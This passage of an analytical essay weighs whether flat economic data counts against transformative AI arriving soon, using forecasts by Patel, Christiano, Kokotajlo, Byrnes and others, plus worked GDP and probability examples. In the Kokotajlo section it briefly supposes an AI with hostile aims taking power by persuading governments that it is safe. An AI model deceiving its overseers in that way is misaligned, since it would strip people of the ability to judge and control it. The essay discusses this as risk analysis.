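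A large number of AI workers could go unnoticed in the growth figures. Suppose labour receives 70 per cent of income and other capital stays fixed. In an economy with 160 million workers, AI that did the work of a million average employees would raise output by about 0.4 per cent. A single year's productivity growth has to exceed its average by about 2.9 percentage points to stand out, which would take roughly 6.7 million such AI workers added in one year. The lack of a clear break in productivity growth therefore shows that AI has not replaced workers on a very large scale, but it doesn't rule out AI doing the work of a million employees.

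If human-like AI would spread within months, as Patel argues, the missing effects are strong evidence that nobody has it yet. But they hardly count against its arrival in 2033, because nobody would expect its effects in 2026. Patel himself expects such AI within a decade or two. If he is right about how fast it would spread, people will also get little warning from the economy before it spreads.

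### The revenue test

Patel proposes a test that doesn't depend on national accounts. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies should be willing to pay trillions for AI that could do the same work. He wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' revenues were too low by a factor of 10,000.

That gap now looks much smaller. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If both are right, together they take in about $135 billion a year. That is 0.45 per cent of the $30 trillion in wages, or too low by a factor of about 220. Patel's factor was an exaggeration even when he wrote, since it implied revenue of about $3 billion for the whole industry.

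He expected AI revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and at this pace it will do so well before then. This counts against his view that models become more useful only as slowly as people with long timelines predict. But it doesn't refute his main claim, because $135 billion is still far less than human-like AI should earn by his reasoning.

But comparing AI revenue with wages may set the standard too high. Suppose an AI could do the work of a $100,000 employee using $5,000 of computing. If several companies sold equally good systems, competition would push the price towards $5,000. AI could then replace work worth $30 trillion in wages while earning only $1.5 trillion, and $135 billion would be 9 per cent of that potential revenue, compared with 0.45 per cent of the wages. Patel himself expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce. If he is right, low revenue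 is weaker evidence of low ability.

Revenue can also exaggerate what AI achieves. Start-ups may pay for AI with investors' money, and an established firm may pay for AI to write a lot of code that it never releases. Revenue reflects what buyers expect to gain, so it becomes better evidence once they have renewed their contracts a few times.

### Organisations and slow diffusion

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, attributes more of the difficulty to organisations. According to Valence, a company that sells AI tools to employers, he sees adopting AI as a problem of incentives and organisational design rather than information technology. He also accepts that the models contribute, and told Sana Labs in an interview that AI is hard to fit into existing work because it is good at some things and bad at others.

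According to Valence, expert judges compared AI and human work on complex professional tasks without knowing which was which, and they preferred the best model's work or called a tie 72 per cent of the time. Mollick can take this as a sign that firms are wasting what AI can already do. Patel can answer that the judges scored separate tasks with clear instructions, while a job also requires noticing which task needs doing.

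New firms could help settle the disagreement, because they have no old structure to change. If organisation is the main obstacle, firms built around AI should soon outgrow older rivals while employing far fewer people, but they will need almost as many if the main obstacle is AI's limited ability. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output more in recent code projects than in older ones. That fits Mollick's explanation, but new code may also be easier for AI to work with.

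In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. They distinguish this spread from progress in AI methods and from the development of useful products. Better methods can arrive in months, but a hospital still has to test a product, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Their argument is strongest where errors are dangerous and regulators have to approve each use, and weaker for work such as translation or programming, where a customer can switch to an AI supplier without asking anyone to reorganise.

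Byrnes's comparison raises a different problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. The lags of steam and electricity show how long people took to learn to use a tool. An AI that could set itself up, learn the job and correct its own mistakes would do much of that work itself. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that someone still has to give the AI permission, and that people have good reasons to do so slowly.

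Their low forecast for the next ten years doesn't rely on flat figures. If diffusion takes decades, transformation by 2036 was improbable before anyone looked at the data, and we would expect flat figures now whether or not it was coming by then. With the probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 used earlier, a forecast of 3 per cent would fall only to 2.8 per cent. It would be a mistake to give a low forecast because AI spreads slowly, then lower it much further because AI has not yet spread.

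Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, treats ability and diffusion as separate unknowns. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs and when it does half of them. That time includes releasing the system, getting past regulation and training it for particular uses. Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap is under three years. It could be that short if AI became extremely good at arranging its own adoption, and much longer if regulators resisted and AI was not clever enough to get around them. A forecaster who uses his definition has to estimate both when capable AI will arrive and how long the gap will last, and flat figures today have different implications for each estimate.

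### Visible growth before the fastest change

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expects AI to raise growth visibly before the most extreme acceleration. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate.

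Two hypothetical growth paths show what the test requires. If annual growth starts at 3 per cent and doubles every year, it goes 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 per cent. World output more than doubles in the four years before growth reaches 96 per cent, so this path passes. If growth stays at 3 per cent for four years and then jumps to 300 per cent, output rises by only 13 per cent before the jump, so the path fails.

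In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) sets out an argument he associates with Christiano. AI's advantages over human workers, such as speed and the ability to run many copies, could make up for its weaknesses, so it would become useful before it matched people at everything. Someone would sell these weaker systems, and their effects would accumulate before the strongest systems arrived. The revenue figures support at least the first part of this argument, since companies are paying large sums for AI that still needs a good deal of supervision.

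Byrnes replies that steady progress requires a bottleneck that lets an AI do impressive work but keeps it from becoming superhuman even after hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think what that bottleneck would be.

Even if Christiano is right, the warning may be short. On the path where the growth rate doubles every year, it is still 3 per cent five years before it reaches 96 per cent. A forecaster who agrees with him should treat flat growth figures in 2026 as strong evidence against an explosion in 2029, but as almost no evidence about one in 2036.

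### Decisive change before growth

Kokotajlo gives an example of how someone could draw too confident a conclusion from flat growth figures. People told him that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2032 should give close to a 50 per cent chance to world growth of 8 per cent a year by 2025. The world economy grew far more slowly than that in 2025. Suppose such growth had a 90 per cent chance of appearing by 2025 if transformative AI was coming by 2032, and almost no chance if it wasn't. Its absence should then have cut the forecast from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the 90 per cent chance were only 10 per cent, the forecast should have fallen to about 47 per cent.

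Kokotajlo defends something closer to the 10 per cent, because he thinks the point of no return for reducing AI risk could come before growth rises. One reason is cost. He imagines an AI as capable as a person that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A company would not use it to replace a $50-an-hour accountant, but a political faction might pay for its advice. If the cost halved every six months, it would take almost four years to fall to $50.

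He also points out that taking power may require less than transforming an economy. Raising growth would take new products, factories and robots, while an AI with hostile aims might only have to persuade governments that it was safe, which some people would already be arguing. In other scenarios, rival governments keep the best AI for themselves, or AI makes persuasion so effective that people can no longer reason together about the risks.

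Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquests. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while growth in estimated world output still looked much as it had since antiquity. He warns against relying on the comparison. It also supports a narrower point than he needs, because anyone who looked at ports, fleets and treaties could see the conquests, even though they would not have been visible in world output.

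The objection Kokotajlo takes most seriously is that AI would have major commercial uses before any point of no return, so a lack of such uses is some evidence against short timelines. He agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better measure than world output. Another objection is that there are far more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so AI should become useful first. He replies that growth might not speed up until AI automates 30 per cent of human tasks, and by then AI might be able to cause at least one kind of catastrophe. But both the 30 per cent figure and the claim that the dangerous abilities would be among the first are guesses.

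Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, has long argued that a superintelligence could appear in a world much like today's, and that experts may not agree it is close until it has arrived. According to Byrnes, Yudkowsky expected AI to improve itself rapidly because human brains are inefficient at AI research and human institutions are even more so. If so, the speed of AI research would be a much more relevant measure than GDP.

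Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion without relying on AI that improves itself. He expects a new kind of AI, closer to the human brain than today's language models. It would look unimpressive until shortly before it became superhuman. Getting from one to the other would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and the elapsed time would be two years at most, perhaps less than a week. Developers would probably still be testing it, so it would have earned nothing and had no visible effect on the economy.

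For Byrnes, flat figures are about equally likely whether or not such AI is near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Slow growth is therefore little evidence against his view, but he also can't count rising AI revenue or a productivity boom in its favour. His case has to rest on evidence about how brains and learning algorithms work. He says he doesn't know of a bottleneck that would slow the last stage down, but one could still exist.

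### What GDP can hide

All these arguments assume that GDP would rise if AI changed the economy enough. The AI researcher John Wentworth doubts that it would. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), he asks how American output can have grown only sixfold since 1960 when people now carry devices that nobody could have bought then at any price.

His example is an economy that makes 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each worth $1. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units instead of 3. Output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but rises only 36 per cent, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones. Real GDP at recent prices gives little weight to goods that have become cheap, so it mostly reflects the goods that technology has improved least.

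American statisticians no longer use one year's prices for the whole series. They compare each year with the one before, take the geometric mean of the growth at old prices and at new prices, and link the results together. Wentworth mentions this method, called chaining, but thinks his point survives over long periods. Extending his example shows how far he is right. Suppose that every year brass becomes ten times cheaper and people buy five times as much:

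| Year | Brass as a share of spending | GDP growth at the previous year's prices | At the current year's prices | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 200% | 36% | 102% |
| 2 | 20% | 133% | 19% | 67% |
| 3 | 11% | 80% | 10% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 44% | 5% | 23% |

Chained GDP shows the brass revolution most clearly at the start. The effect becomes less visible as brass's share of spending falls, even though brass production keeps growing just as fast. If brass had begun at 1 per cent of spending instead of half, the first year's breakthrough would have raised GDP by only about 2 per cent.

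Some commenters on Wentworth's post think the small weight is correct, because an early transistor helped plan a flight to the Moon while a billionth one lets someone watch another video. One notes that wine made in 2058 is impossible to buy today and will be cheap in 2058, which is an enormous fall in price but not a revolution. Wentworth answers that he is asking whether a smooth GDP curve means that technology advances smoothly, and isn't using GDP to measure welfare. He thinks a smooth curve does not mean this.

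Another commenter imagines a pill that gives everyone thirty more years of healthy life. If it went on sale at a high price that gradually fell, GDP would rise for years. If it were almost free from the first day, GDP might even fall, because people would spend less on health care and many medical workers would lose their jobs. Byrnes similarly argues in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* that a technology can change the world while adding little to GDP if it is cheap and regulation keeps other sectors expensive. One of his readers replies that AI would have to transform many industries to transform the world, and that real GDP would then show it.

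The reader's reply is the stronger argument for AI that replaces workers. Electronics were a small part of spending in 1960, but the wages of knowledge workers are a large part of the economy today. If AI made their work ten times cheaper and people bought much more of it, that work would start with a large weight in GDP, as brass does in the example, and chained GDP would jump. AI's effects could be harder to see in GDP if its main benefits were free, if people wanted little more of the work it made cheap, or if it changed politics or war rather than production.

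Someone who defines transformation as growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year can't say that it has already happened but GDP has hidden it. Wentworth's argument helps someone who defines it as a drastic change in how people live or who holds power, but that person needs other measures to show the change.

### When "it takes time" cannot be wrong

"It takes time" is a reasonable explanation for missing effects as long as some amount of time would be too long. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that a technology will eventually have a large effect. She thinks the effect is equally likely to begin in any year up to some longest possible lag. As the years pass without it, her confidence should fall:

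| Longest lag she considers possible | At the start | After 4 years without the effect | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 80% | 71% | 44% |
| 30 years | 80% | 78% | 75% |

After four years with no effect, someone who allows 30 years for it to begin should lose very little confidence that it will come, but she should think it less likely to come soon than someone who allows 10 years. She should see only a 30 per cent chance of it beginning in the next ten years, while the other person should see a 71 per cent chance of it beginning in the next six.

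The lag explanation becomes untestable if its supporters extend the longest lag every time it runs out. It can also fail sooner, because people have to go through several stages: getting access to AI, using it often, reorganising their work around it, and then selling more or spending less. If the earliest and heaviest users have finished reorganising and still gain nothing, a lag among everyone else can't explain the missing gains. Software developers are the closest to that group so far, and their releases have risen much less than the amount of code they write.

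Sceptics can protect their view in the same way, by saying each time AI passes a test that the test never measured what mattered. Patel admits that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3, which Google released in late 2025, could automate half of knowledge work. He thinks it is reasonable to conclude that jobs involve more than he had realised, and he expects to reach the same conclusion again by 2030. This is a fair response to surprising evidence, but if he would have drawn the same conclusion whatever the models could do, their progress on tests never affected his forecast. His revenue figure partly reduces this problem, because he can't easily reinterpret a standard of trillions of dollars a year.

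### Questions for a claim that transformation is near

Anyone who says that transformation is near, or that missing effects prove it isn't, should be able to say which series ought to move, by how much, by when, and what else would move it. These are the answers that some of the writers have given, with the last column added for comparison:

| Claim | What should move | By how much | By when | What else could move it |
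|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: growth rises visibly first | World output | Doubles in four years | Before it first doubles in one year | Recovery from a deep slump, for a year or two |
| Patel: human-like AI would spread quickly | AI companies' revenue | Trillions of dollars a year | Soon after such AI is available, with no exact date | Spending by start-ups that never make a profit |
| Alexander: capable AI may take years to spread | Share of knowledge jobs that AI does | Half | 25% chance of under three years after AI could do 90% | A recession that closes offices |
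| Kokotajlo: decisive change may come before growth | Market value of leading AI companies | No figure | No date | Lower interest rates, or a bubble |

The choice of data series matters most for diffuse effects. In *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short online discussion, one participant asks which measures would have shown computers replacing typists. GDP would not have, because typists' pay was too small a part of it. A count of typists would have shown the decline, and records of what their former employers bought could have helped explain it.

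A claim about AI can be equally specific. A forecaster might predict that by the end of 2029, output per hour in finance and professional services will have grown 3 percentage points a year faster than in construction and transport for three years running, after allowing for any earlier difference. Better measurement of financial services or a slump in building could produce part of that gap, so she should also say how she would check for both. She should then write down how likely the gap would be if transformation were near, and how likely if it were not. If she gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, seeing the gap would raise a 20 per cent forecast of near transformation to 60 per cent, and not seeing it would lower the forecast to about 10 per cent.
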